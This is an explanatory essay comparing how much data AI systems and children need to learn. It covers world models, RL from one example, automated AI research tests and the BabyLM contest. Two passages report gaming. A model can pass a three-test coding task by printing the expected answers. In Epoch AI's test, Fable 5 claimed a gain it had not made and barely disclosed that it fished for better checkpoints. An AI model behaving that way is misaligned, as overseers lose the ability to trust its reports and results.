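Atari games are small enough for a program to learn most of their rules in two hours. Minecraft is a harder test, and finding a diamond takes a long series of tasks, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human examples. It did this within 100 million steps of live play, or about 1,400 hours.

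Its successor, Dreamer 4, had no live practice. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, started with 2,541 hours of play that contractors had recorded for an earlier OpenAI project. They first trained a world model to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions, then trained the system to imitate the contractors and to recognise success at 20 tasks, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, the system practised those tasks inside the world model. Earlier work by OpenAI had used 270,000 hours of web video, about 100 times as much, and without live practice its agent rarely got beyond making sticks.

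Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of its hour-long test games and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. The researchers guided it through the intermediate tasks in order, so it didn't have to discover that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Its world model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play and sometimes gets the player's inventory wrong.

Dreamer 4 used more hours of play than DreamerV3, although it is often described as needing little data. It needed less live practice, which matters a great deal for a robot that might break something while learning. Its task was also harder, because it had to craft items with a mouse, while DreamerV3 could use shortcuts.

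The best support for the argument about prior knowledge comes from a side experiment in which Hafner and colleagues gave the world model all the video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. On one measure of picture accuracy, the model still gained 85% of the benefit of having every action. In another test, it was given actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, yet it predicted their effects fairly well in two very different regions that it had seen only in video without the actions. A learner that has watched enough may therefore need little practice to learn what its own actions do. People make roughly the same argument about a teenager learning to drive.

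*Embodied Graph* (November 2026) reported that its method was the only one of several compared, including DreamerV3, to find diamonds in Minecraft within 5 million live steps, or about 70 hours at DreamerV3's rate of play. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond, but has already learned the game. People typically take 45 hours to finish the main story, which is a better guide to how long a newcomer needs and suggests that people are still well ahead.

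### Whether imagined practice counts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with the billions of miles that went into self-driving cars. But he says no known general learning algorithm could drive like a person even after the equivalent of 18 years of experience in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car with little instruction. If one could, he reasons, using it would be far easier than what the car companies have done, so somebody would already have tried it.

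Byrnes's critics answer partly that such a model would be too large for a car's computer, but that wouldn't stop anyone from demonstrating the method in a data centre. Some of them think a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could probably learn to drive from about two years of varied driving. That is far more than 30 hours, and they concede that some ideas are still missing, especially for learning a world model that carries over to new tasks. Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument, at least about what existing algorithms can do.

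Byrnes also objects to leaving imagined practice out of the count. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, played about 40 million games against itself. If it turned out that 100 games were enough to learn the rules and the rest could take place inside a world model, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still want to know about the other 39,999,900. A person mostly takes in nothing new while replaying a chess game in their head, so in people such practice replaces experience instead of adding to it.

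Whether he is right depends on the purpose of the comparison. A robotics company with few recordings cares only about how much real experience a system needs, and would gladly use computation in place of more. By the definition in the first section, which counts distinct examples once, EfficientZero V2 is sample-efficient. But someone who wants to know whether a network learns in the same way as a brain has to count the imagined games too, which makes the network's two hours of Atari less comparable to a person's.

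Byrnes gives other reasons to think experience alone doesn't explain human learning, such as the abilities of blind and deafblind people, who receive much less sensory data.

### What evolution can have supplied

If a lifetime of experience doesn't fully explain the difference, evolution might, as a form of earlier training. But the size of the genome limits how much information people can inherit through their genes.

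The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, which makes the whole genome about 750 megabytes. StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, a summary of one of Patel's interviews, gives about 3 gigabytes, which would be right only if each pair took up a whole byte. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters that Je and Raffel fine-tuned takes up 16 gigabytes in the usual format, and would need 4 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. The leading models are far larger. Evolution therefore can't have handed down anything like the contents of a trained model, especially since only part of the genome concerns the brain.

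Evolution could have handed down a good way to train a brain. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, develops this idea in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with Patel. Developers tend to train models with simple measures of error, such as how well the model predicts the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many specialised measures, for different parts of the brain and different stages of childhood. He compares them to a lot of computer code that sets a curriculum for the brain.

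He borrows an example from Byrnes's theory of the brain. A baby might inherit a crude detector that makes it flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards it. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from everything else the child knows. In time the word "spider" is enough to cause alarm, although no gene encodes the word. A short inherited program has become connected to a large body of learned knowledge.

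Some evidence suggests that rewards can make this much difference. In Dubey's smaller game, a standard reinforcement learning program had not come close to finishing after 10 million steps, while one with a reward for curiosity finished in about 4 million. Dubey and colleagues also point out that the knowledge their players relied on most appears earliest in childhood. Two-month-old babies expect objects to move as connected wholes, and babies begin to group things by similarity at three to five months. This fits with an inherited head start, though babies can also learn a good deal in two months.

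The appeal to evolution is therefore weaker than it first seems. If people had inherited a huge store of facts, their speed would tell us little about how they learn. But they inherit too little information for that, which suggests they inherit rules and rewards that are part of how they learn. Sutskever and Gu believe something close to this. Evolution may have needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find those rules, but a developer who discovered them would not have to repeat it.

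### Timelines and limits on computing power

People who think the comparison is unfair conclude that present methods can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a great discovery. They expect progress from better world models, more varied pretraining, well-designed rewards and larger networks. On this view, slow learning is no reason to think that AGI is far away. Others note that nobody knows how to close the gap in sample efficiency, and conclude that AGI probably isn't near.

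Byrnes agrees that something fundamental is missing but concludes, more worryingly, that someone could find it at any time. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that an ordinary gaming graphics card could probably run a human-level system at human speed. One of his reasons is that the brain, despite its 100 trillion connections, may hold no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. He guesses that a single card would also be enough to train the system.

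This matters for proposals to restrain dangerous AI by limiting who can use large amounts of computing power. If Byrnes is right, such limits would fail once the better algorithm became known, since millions of people own a suitable graphics card. His opponents think training would take at least a thousand times more computing power than the best consumer card provides, because the known ways of learning from less data mostly involve more computation. If they are right, the limits would remain useful, and developers who wanted sample-efficient systems would need even more chips.

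Current experiments tend to support the second view, but there are exceptions. Feigenbaum and colleagues used eight times the computation for a modest gain. However, EfficientZero V2 scored higher than an earlier system, BBF, with a smaller network and fewer updates per step of play, so better methods can sometimes save both data and computation. Results from existing algorithms are also weak evidence about one that nobody has found, and Byrnes bases his estimate mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs, not on how little data it needs.

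Limits on computing power would also matter less once training was over. A company might need a data centre to produce a human-level system, but could then compress it to run on a single card. The compressed copy would probably lack the computing power to learn much more by itself.

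## The case that more data can take the place of efficient learning

Some researchers accept that models learn far less efficiently than people but think developers can afford this inefficiency, because a developer pays to train a skill once and every copy of the model can then use it. Patel doubts this will be enough for general intelligence, but he agrees in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training a model and still make a large profit.

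### The cost of a skill per use

The figures in this example are illustrative assumptions. Training an accountant costs $200,000, and the accountant then does 1,000 jobs a year for 30 years. Teaching a model the same work costs $50 million, including experts, practice material and computation.

| | One accountant | Model, common skill | Model, rare skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $200,000 | $50 million | $50 million |
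| Times used | 30,000 | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| Training cost per use | $6.67 | $0.05 | $500 |

The model costs 250 times as much to train, but if customers use the skill a billion times, its training cost per use is about 133 times lower. The training costs per use are equal at 7.5 million uses. A method that needed a tenth of the data and cost a tenth as much would save 4.5 cents per use of the common skill and $450 per use of the rare one.

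The example leaves out the accountant's salary and the computation needed to run the model. The cost of running models is falling quickly, and in September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. But developers replace their models often, so a single model may be retired before it has been used a billion times. That matters less if they can use the same practice material to train its successor.

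### How developers make data

Much of the new data starts with paid experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer). A rubric for a legal memo might give a point for noticing that a contract lapses if the company changes hands. Patel estimates that the companies supplying this material earn billions of dollars a year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he also describes a supply chain of companies that make practice environments, where an AI model learns to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel.

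Reinforcement learning turns each of these tasks into many more examples:

1. The model makes several attempts at a task.
2. A checker scores each attempt. It may compare the answer with a known one, run a program's tests or apply a rubric.
3. Training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.
4. The updated model tries again, on this task or another.

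Patel describes this as a way of making synthetic data, since the developer spends computation to find good answers and then trains the model on them. A widely used version, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, none is better than average, so training has nothing to reinforce.

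The model therefore needs some chance of success at the start. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, eight attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one success. If it succeeds once in 100,000, even a thousand attempts have only about a 1% chance. First training the model to imitate experts' demonstrations can raise its chance of success enough for reinforcement learning to work.

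The checker matters just as much, because without one the training program can't determine which attempts to reinforce. A poor checker can reinforce attempts that don't solve the task. For example, if a programming task has only three tests, a model can earn full marks by writing a program that prints the three expected answers.

Data is easiest to make where checking it is reliable and takes little effort. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* (2026) that chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming allow unlimited training data, because software can produce and check it without waiting for people or the physical world. He expects AI to far surpass people in such fields, and cites OpenAI's AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Developers have largely succeeded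 in replacing efficient learning with more data in these fields, but psychotherapy and aircraft design have no comparable way to check data.

Patel objects that people who expect a human-like learner soon should see little point in training skills into models one at a time. But a company can reasonably expect such a learner and still train individual skills, since a skill that earns money for two years may pay for itself even if a better learner then makes the training obsolete.

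### Reinforcement learning from one example

Reinforcement learning sometimes needs surprisingly few tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that specialises in mathematics, on a single geometry problem. This raised its score on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

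This is extraordinary sample efficiency if each distinct example is counted only once, but the model made 1,024 attempts at its one problem in every training step, and well over a million in all. It soon solved that problem nearly every time, yet its scores on other problems kept rising. Eventually its written reasoning on the training problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, while its answers to test questions stayed readable and accurate.

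Training on an algebra problem about the wind on a sail worked about as well as training on the geometry problem. Before training, the model already usually reached the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048, and 58% of its attempts gave the correct answer, 12.7. The recorded answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong, but the model gave it in 6% of attempts, and that was enough for training to get started.

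The model almost never earned a reward on two other problems, one because the recorded answer was wrong and the other because the problem was too hard. Training on the first alone raised the MATH500 score by only 18 points, and training on the second alone raised it by only 9. Each of the other problems that Wang and colleagues list raised the score by at least 28 points when used alone.

More surprisingly, the model's score rose to 63.4% when Wang and colleagues gave it no reward and trained it only to vary its output more. This gain was nearly three-quarters as large as the one from the geometry problem. Part of the improvement came from better formatting. Before training, the model sometimes failed to give a final answer, and on one question it repeated the word "Highlight". Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some problems to fixing such faults, though they found that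 the sail problem produced gains beyond this. The effect also depends on the model. Training on the sail problem raised the score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters only from 40.8% to 45.8%, although training on all 1,209 problems raised it even less.

### Whether the training teaches or brings out a skill

A single problem about a sail can't contain enough mathematics to double a model's score. The model had probably learned the mathematics in pretraining, and reinforcement learning made it use what it had learned. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, which strengthens this explanation because the problem can hardly have taught the model any biology.

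Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which parts of an answer reinforcement learning changes. They tested a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters before and after this training, on 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition. Training raised the share of correct attempts from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain. Making the untrained model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35% of the gain.

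The mixture of the two models also solved more problems than the trained model when each had 256 attempts (67.5% against 61.4%). Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of solutions it tried. This fits with an earlier finding by Yue and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, that untrained models caught up with their trained versions when both had enough attempts.

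These results favour the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing skills, but they don't settle the matter. Four per cent of a typical answer in the experiment is about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything written after it, so these tokens may determine whether the answer succeeds. Knowing which tokens to choose at those points could itself be a skill that the model learned through reinforcement learning.

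Systems can certainly learn through reinforcement learning in some circumstances. AlphaZero learned chess entirely from millions of games against itself, although it could use the rules of the game as a perfect checker. Results from small language models trained on school mathematics for a few hundred or a few thousand steps are a poor guide to what much longer training can do.

How far money can make up for inefficient learning depends partly on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills. If it only brings out what the model learned in pretraining, it will do little for fields that pretraining barely covered, and the claim that general intelligence requires learning from little data depends on those fields. If it can teach new skills, developers can extend a model to any field where they can build a good checker and give the model some initial ability.

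### Experience, bought data and the need to keep learning

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating human data is reaching its limits and that AI systems will instead learn mostly by acting in the world and observing the results. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. They suggest that other systems could use measurements from the world as rewards. A health adviser, for example, could use its user's heart rate and sleep.

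A proof checker can check an enormous number of attempts, but a change in a patient's health may take months to appear, and a model can't try a million bad suggestions on a patient. Sample efficiency therefore tends to matter more when a model learns from experience outside software.

Sutton also disagrees with much of what developers now do. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake" and have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that never stop learning. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any learner or simulator, so whatever a system has learned is an approximation that it must keep updating. If they are right, no amount of data collected in advance will be enough.

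Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks this kind of worry is a distraction. His *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) answers an essay by Patel, who had become less optimistic about AI partly because models don't keep learning on the job. Lambert argues that continual learning doesn't matter for the path AI is already on. He expects somebody to solve it eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI, separate from the continuing improvement of language models. He also thinks existing models count as artificial general intelligence. If he is right, a general intelligence doesn't need to learn as people do.

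Continual learning differs from sample efficiency, since a system could keep learning for years and still need a million examples of everything. But Lambert's objection applies to both, because he thinks progress can continue without human-like learning. In October 2026 he said that AI progress was fundamentally about data and better software for running models, according to *lessons from nathan lambert*, a collection of his remarks. Models have improved quickly since his essay, although they still struggle to learn from ongoing experience, which supports his claim about progress. His claim that they are already generally intelligent depends, like Chollet's definition, on how one uses the words.

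Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, also expects added data to bring rapid progress, but he emphasises how much work this takes. He writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that once developers had used nearly all the open web, they had to improve models one subject at a time. To make a model better at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, researchers may have to find or generate data, remove poor text and duplicates, and paraphrase the rest. Teaching a model to use a browser can require many simulated environments, each for a narrow set of tasks.

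This account suggests that the $50 million in the example above would be the price of one skill. At that price, 1,000 skills would cost $50 billion, which the largest companies could raise, but 100,000 would cost $5 trillion. The total would be much lower if related skills shared data or if learning one made the next easier. Ng expects models to generalise to some extent, and whether the approach is affordable depends heavily on how much they do.

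### Leaving the problem to automated researchers

For skills that remain too expensive to teach with more data, proponents of this approach plan to fall back on automated researchers, which would find ways for models to learn from less data. Recent tests give some idea of whether models that learn inefficiently can do that research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that comes close to the work required. In the test, two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

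On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and some of its gain came from lucky results among nearly identical runs. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and they think even that came from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 claimed an improvement but had made none. It described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet barely mentioned them in its write-up.

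Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the human paper. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Neither matched the original, so the models also had trouble carrying out a known idea.

The test covers only one invention, and Epoch AI chose it because it had worked. Most human teams with the same budget would probably also fail to match a given successful paper. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar outcome with other questions. A team based at Princeton gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars and the research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected both attempts. The agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they abandoned their most ambitious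 aims within a day. Both stopped with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

AI does much better at research when it has a score to maximise. According to The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 improved a model on all ten tests of bad behaviour that Anthropic set them. The agents took about six hours on average to beat what experienced researchers had proposed. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

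Researchers can also score sample efficiency, at least on a small scale. The company Prime Intellect has asked agents to reach a set validation loss in as few training steps as possible, which is close to asking them to make a model learn from less text. But a method may work only on the small model that the agents used to develop it. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes such a case. Nine copies of Claude worked on a way for a weak model to train a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the stronger model's potential, while two human researchers recovered 23%, but the method made no significant difference to one of Anthropic's production models.

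The fallback might also work if AI only speeds up the human researchers working on the problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The evaluation group METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Naam calculates that AI's effect on its own development would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself without further outside effort.

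Faster progress overall doesn't mean that researchers are closer to building models that learn from little data. They could just be getting quicker at making data and running experiments. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers said they had worked out solutions jointly with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. Another still felt better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

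## Models trained on as much language and video as a child gets

Estimates of how much more language a model needs than a person run from thousands of times to millions. Much of the spread comes from the choice of person and model. Suppose that someone hears 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day until the age of 18:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Developers of the leading models rarely publish the size of their training sets, but 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens is a plausible range. That is about 50,000 to 500,000 times the number of words a person takes in, and these multiples fall by a quarter if the words are converted to tokens.

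In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) puts a soft upper bound of a million words a month on what a person hears, almost exactly the rate in the sum above. His lower bound is 100,000 a month, which children in homes with little conversation may hear. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year. The table compares Frank's totals with the 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, used to train Llama 3.

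| Person | Words received | How many times more Llama 3 received |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 1.9 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 190,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 375,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears a lot and reads a lot | 400 million | 28,000 |

A factor of a million is therefore near the top of the range, and for Llama 3 it applies only to a young child whom people rarely talk to. But the low counts may be more informative. Frank points out that a child who hears much less language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so most of the words heard in a talkative household can't be necessary to learn them.

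*AI Learning Efficiency*, a post on a Wellesley College website, makes the extremely generous assumption that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which adds up to 105 million words by the age of four. Even so, Llama 3 was trained on about 100,000 times that amount.

Frank offers three explanations for the gap, all of which may be true. Evolution may give children a head start, such as a basic grasp of objects and of other people. Children also see, touch and taste the things that words refer to, while models learn about the world mostly from text. And much of what children hear comes from conversations they take part in, often in simplified speech. Frank adds that some of the gap may come from unequal tests, because researchers tend to give models hard reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help.

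### The BabyLM challenge

One way to investigate these explanations is to give a model no more words than a child hears and see what it learns. Since 2023, a group of linguists and computer scientists has run a yearly contest on this principle, called BabyLM. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. At 2,000 words an hour, a child would reach 10 million at about ten months and 100 million at eight and a half years. (The Slowrun contest's 100 million tokens are about 75 million words.)

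Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set out the current rules. Entrants may choose their own text or use the organisers' collection, which contains:

- 28 million words of transcribed conversation with children
- 26 million words of children's stories
- 22 million words of film subtitles
- 15 million words of Wikipedia in simple English
- 8 million words of other conversation

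Since 2025, the rules have also limited how many times a model may be trained on the same text, normally to ten passes. Ten passes over 100 million words still add up to a billion words, which would take a person 85 years to hear at 32,000 words a day.

The best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The books on the shelf are old" and "The books on the shelf is old". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Other tests use a similar method to measure different kinds of knowledge:

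- EWoK covers basic knowledge of the world.
- COMPS introduces made-up words for kinds of things, and checks whether the model expects them to share the properties of a broader category.
- Entity tracking describes objects going in and out of boxes, then asks what a box contains.
- GlobalPIQA covers physical common sense.

Two entries from 2026 show how uneven the results are. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) altered the part of the network that draws information from earlier words, so that some of it carries only the relations between words, not their meanings. Their best model ranked sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word track in September. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, Meyer (2026) built a model that learns to divide words into pieces as it trains, instead of starting with a fixed list of tokens. The table gives percentage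 scores after training on 100 million words, with the organisers' ordinary GPT-2 model for comparison.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | Brasoveanu and colleagues | Meyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50 | 74.7 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50 | 54.4 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| Shared properties (COMPS) | 50 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 57.8 |
| Contents of boxes (entity tracking) | 20 | 16.9 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
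| Physical common sense (GlobalPIQA) | 37.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 40.0 |

Brasoveanu and colleagues' model got nearly 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score in grammar, but less than 20% of the way in world knowledge. Its score of 59.5 on EWoK, the world-knowledge test, was still the highest in its track at the time.

The box scores are hard to interpret. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) found that masked models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, scored about 42% on this test before any training. The scoring method favours answers of certain lengths with certain common words. Brasoveanu and colleagues also trained one model three times from different random starting points. Two runs scored about 21% and the third scored 34%.

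A child-sized amount of text can also produce different skills depending on what it contains. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compared models trained on BabyLM's collection with models trained on the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The BabyLM text led to better grammar, while the encyclopaedia often led to better box-tracking, though the box test is a poor measure of that skill.

### What has worked, and how much help it had

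The most successful method so far is GPT-BERT, which won the BabyLM Challenge in 2024. It trains one network both to predict the next token, as GPT models do, and to fill in hidden words. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report that it scored 81% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, after training on 10 million words, and 86% after training on 100 million. These were the best results they found. Individual people score close to 90%, and the majority answer from a group of people scores 96%.

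The 2025 round made little progress on this. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, retrained GPT-BERT within the new limit of ten passes through the training text. One version trained on 100 million words averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the winner of that year's 100-million-word track, a diffusion model, averaged 58.4. The winner of the 10-million-word track averaged nearly the same, 58.3. Its training method hid words more often if the model predicted them poorly. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy text before hard text, but this has not helped consistently in any round.

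On BLiMP, some of the 2025 models came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They did worse than both that model and people on GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after fine-tuning on those tasks. A child-sized amount of text therefore seems to be enough to learn much of what large models know about common grammar, but not to match their understanding of what sentences imply.

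Some of the best results also depend on models that learned from far more text. Edman and Fraser's model, described in *Qwenfant* (2026), led the new track for English, Dutch and Chinese when they submitted it. They first joined short utterances into longer passages, since an utterance such as "Right" teaches a model very little on its own. This raised the model's average score from 39.5 to 45.8. They then used an existing model, Qwen2.5, to shorten the English passages and translate them into the other two languages, which raised the score to 48.5. A larger network that processed individual characters raised it to 50.2.

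The rules count the words that a helper model like Qwen2.5 generates, but not the words it was trained on. GPT-BERT's winning version had similar help, since a third of its text came from Cosmopedia, a collection generated by a language model. These entries are good evidence about how to prepare text for a small model, but weaker evidence that a network could learn as much from what a child hears. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's text was speech addressed to children.

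### Grammar that the models miss

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), an account of the first round, concludes that the high BLiMP scores reflect real generalisations about grammar. This seems right for common constructions, but Bazin and colleagues describe others on which small models score little better than chance.

To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who used the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely make this mistake, although most questions they hear fit either rule. Small language models tend to follow the simpler rule, and models trained on 10 million or 50 million words do barely better than guessing on such questions.

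More text within a child's range doesn't seem to help much. Bazin and colleagues observe that models trained on 100 million words learn most of their grammar from the first 10 million. The next 90 million add less than one might expect, and mostly in areas where the models already did fairly well.

Linguists have argued since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s that children could not learn such rules without inborn constraints on what a grammar can be. Some researchers now cite language models as a refutation. Bazin and colleagues reject that refutation because the models that handle grammar as well as people were trained on far more text than any person reads, while models trained on as much language as a child gets fail on the constructions in dispute. They add that these failures don't show that inborn constraints are necessary, since another kind of network might succeed.

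The comparison between models and children is also questionable, because children don't hear their whole childhood ten times over and nobody agrees on how much of a realistic training set should be speech, stories or television. One argument for training a model on the same data repeatedly is that people remember what they have heard and can learn from it again. BabyLM's organisers accept this to a degree, but they consider hundreds of passes through the data implausible.

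### Adding pictures and conversation

BabyLM has also tested rough versions of two of Frank's explanations. In one track, entrants could train on captioned pictures as well as text. In another, a larger model could teach the small model by scoring or correcting its writing. According to Choshen and colleagues, none of the picture entries beat the organisers' baselines, and none of the taught models beat the best models trained on text alone. Few people entered these tracks, and the organisers merged both into the main ones for 2026.

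Training models on simple speech has had little effect either. Bazin and colleagues cite a comparison of two GPT-2 models, each trained on 4.3 million words, one from conversations with children and the other from Wikipedia. Both models got the same score on BLiMP.

These results count against the idea that pictures, a teacher or simpler sentences would be enough to close the gap for existing networks. They are only weak evidence against Frank's explanations as he meant them, because a child takes part in conversations and handles objects, while the models read transcripts and saw captioned photographs. The organisers also supplied the picture track's images in an already processed form, which may have held entrants back.

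### Learning from a child's own view

The SAYCam recordings come closer to what a child sees and hears. Three young children wore cameras on their heads for about two hours a week. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from one of the children, recorded when he was between 6 and 25 months old. If he was awake for 12 hours a day, that is about 1% of his waking hours over the period.

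The researchers paired about 37,500 transcribed utterances with video frames from the same moments. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and less alike when they didn't. The data had no labels showing which object a word referred to, so the model could learn "ball" only because a ball was in view more often when someone said the word.

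In the main test, the model received a word and had to choose which of four frames from the child's video matched it. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. On photographs of objects against a plain background, it averaged about 35%.

This shows that an ordinary network can learn to match some names to objects from a tiny part of one child's experience, without inborn knowledge of what words are likely to mean. It doesn't show that children learn this way, or that the model learned to do more with language, such as putting words together and asking for things, as a two-year-old usually can. The model also worked from written transcripts, so it never had to pick out words from a stream of sound.

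Such learning also doesn't carry over well to other places. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on SAYCam, which covers only four homes, did very poorly on Ego4D, a collection of video that 923 people recorded at 74 sites. A model may learn to recognise a glove partly from where gloves usually appear in those homes, which wouldn't help in a stranger's workshop.

Brenden Lake, the senior researcher on the study, told Scientific American that today's models can make meaningful generalisations from less input than they get. That is a fair conclusion about naming familiar objects, but 22 words are a narrow basis for a claim about models in general.

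Training on video alone gives a stronger result. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), Emin Orhan and Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of one child's video, with no labels or speech. On a range of visual tests, the best networks averaged 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Other networks, trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture, got an object's rough outline and colour right but did less well on finer details. Training on recordings from two other children gave similar results.

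*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) trains models on a larger collection of footage, BabyView, which holds more than 800 hours from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. It warns that existing tests often use words that rarely occur in such recordings, so a low score may reflect the test's vocabulary more than the model's ability to learn. Even 800 hours is less than a tenth of the time one child spends awake between those ages. The video experiments therefore give a model only a small fraction of what a child sees and hears. BabyLM provides as many words as a child hears, but almost none of the sights.

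### How the gap varies from skill to skill

The ratio of 50,000 or more compares everything a model is trained on with everything one person hears. But the model also learns law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, which most people never learn. The gap for a single skill can be much smaller.

The gap between the amount of text a network needs and the amount a child needs may be very small for common grammar. Bazin and colleagues cite research suggesting that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words. GPT-BERT came within about four points of an individual person on the BLiMP grammar benchmark with 100 million words, though it read them many times. Gaining the last few points, or learning the constructions that small models get wrong, might require far more text. But these results don't suggest that a network needs tens of thousands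 of times more text than a child to learn that "the books" goes with "are".

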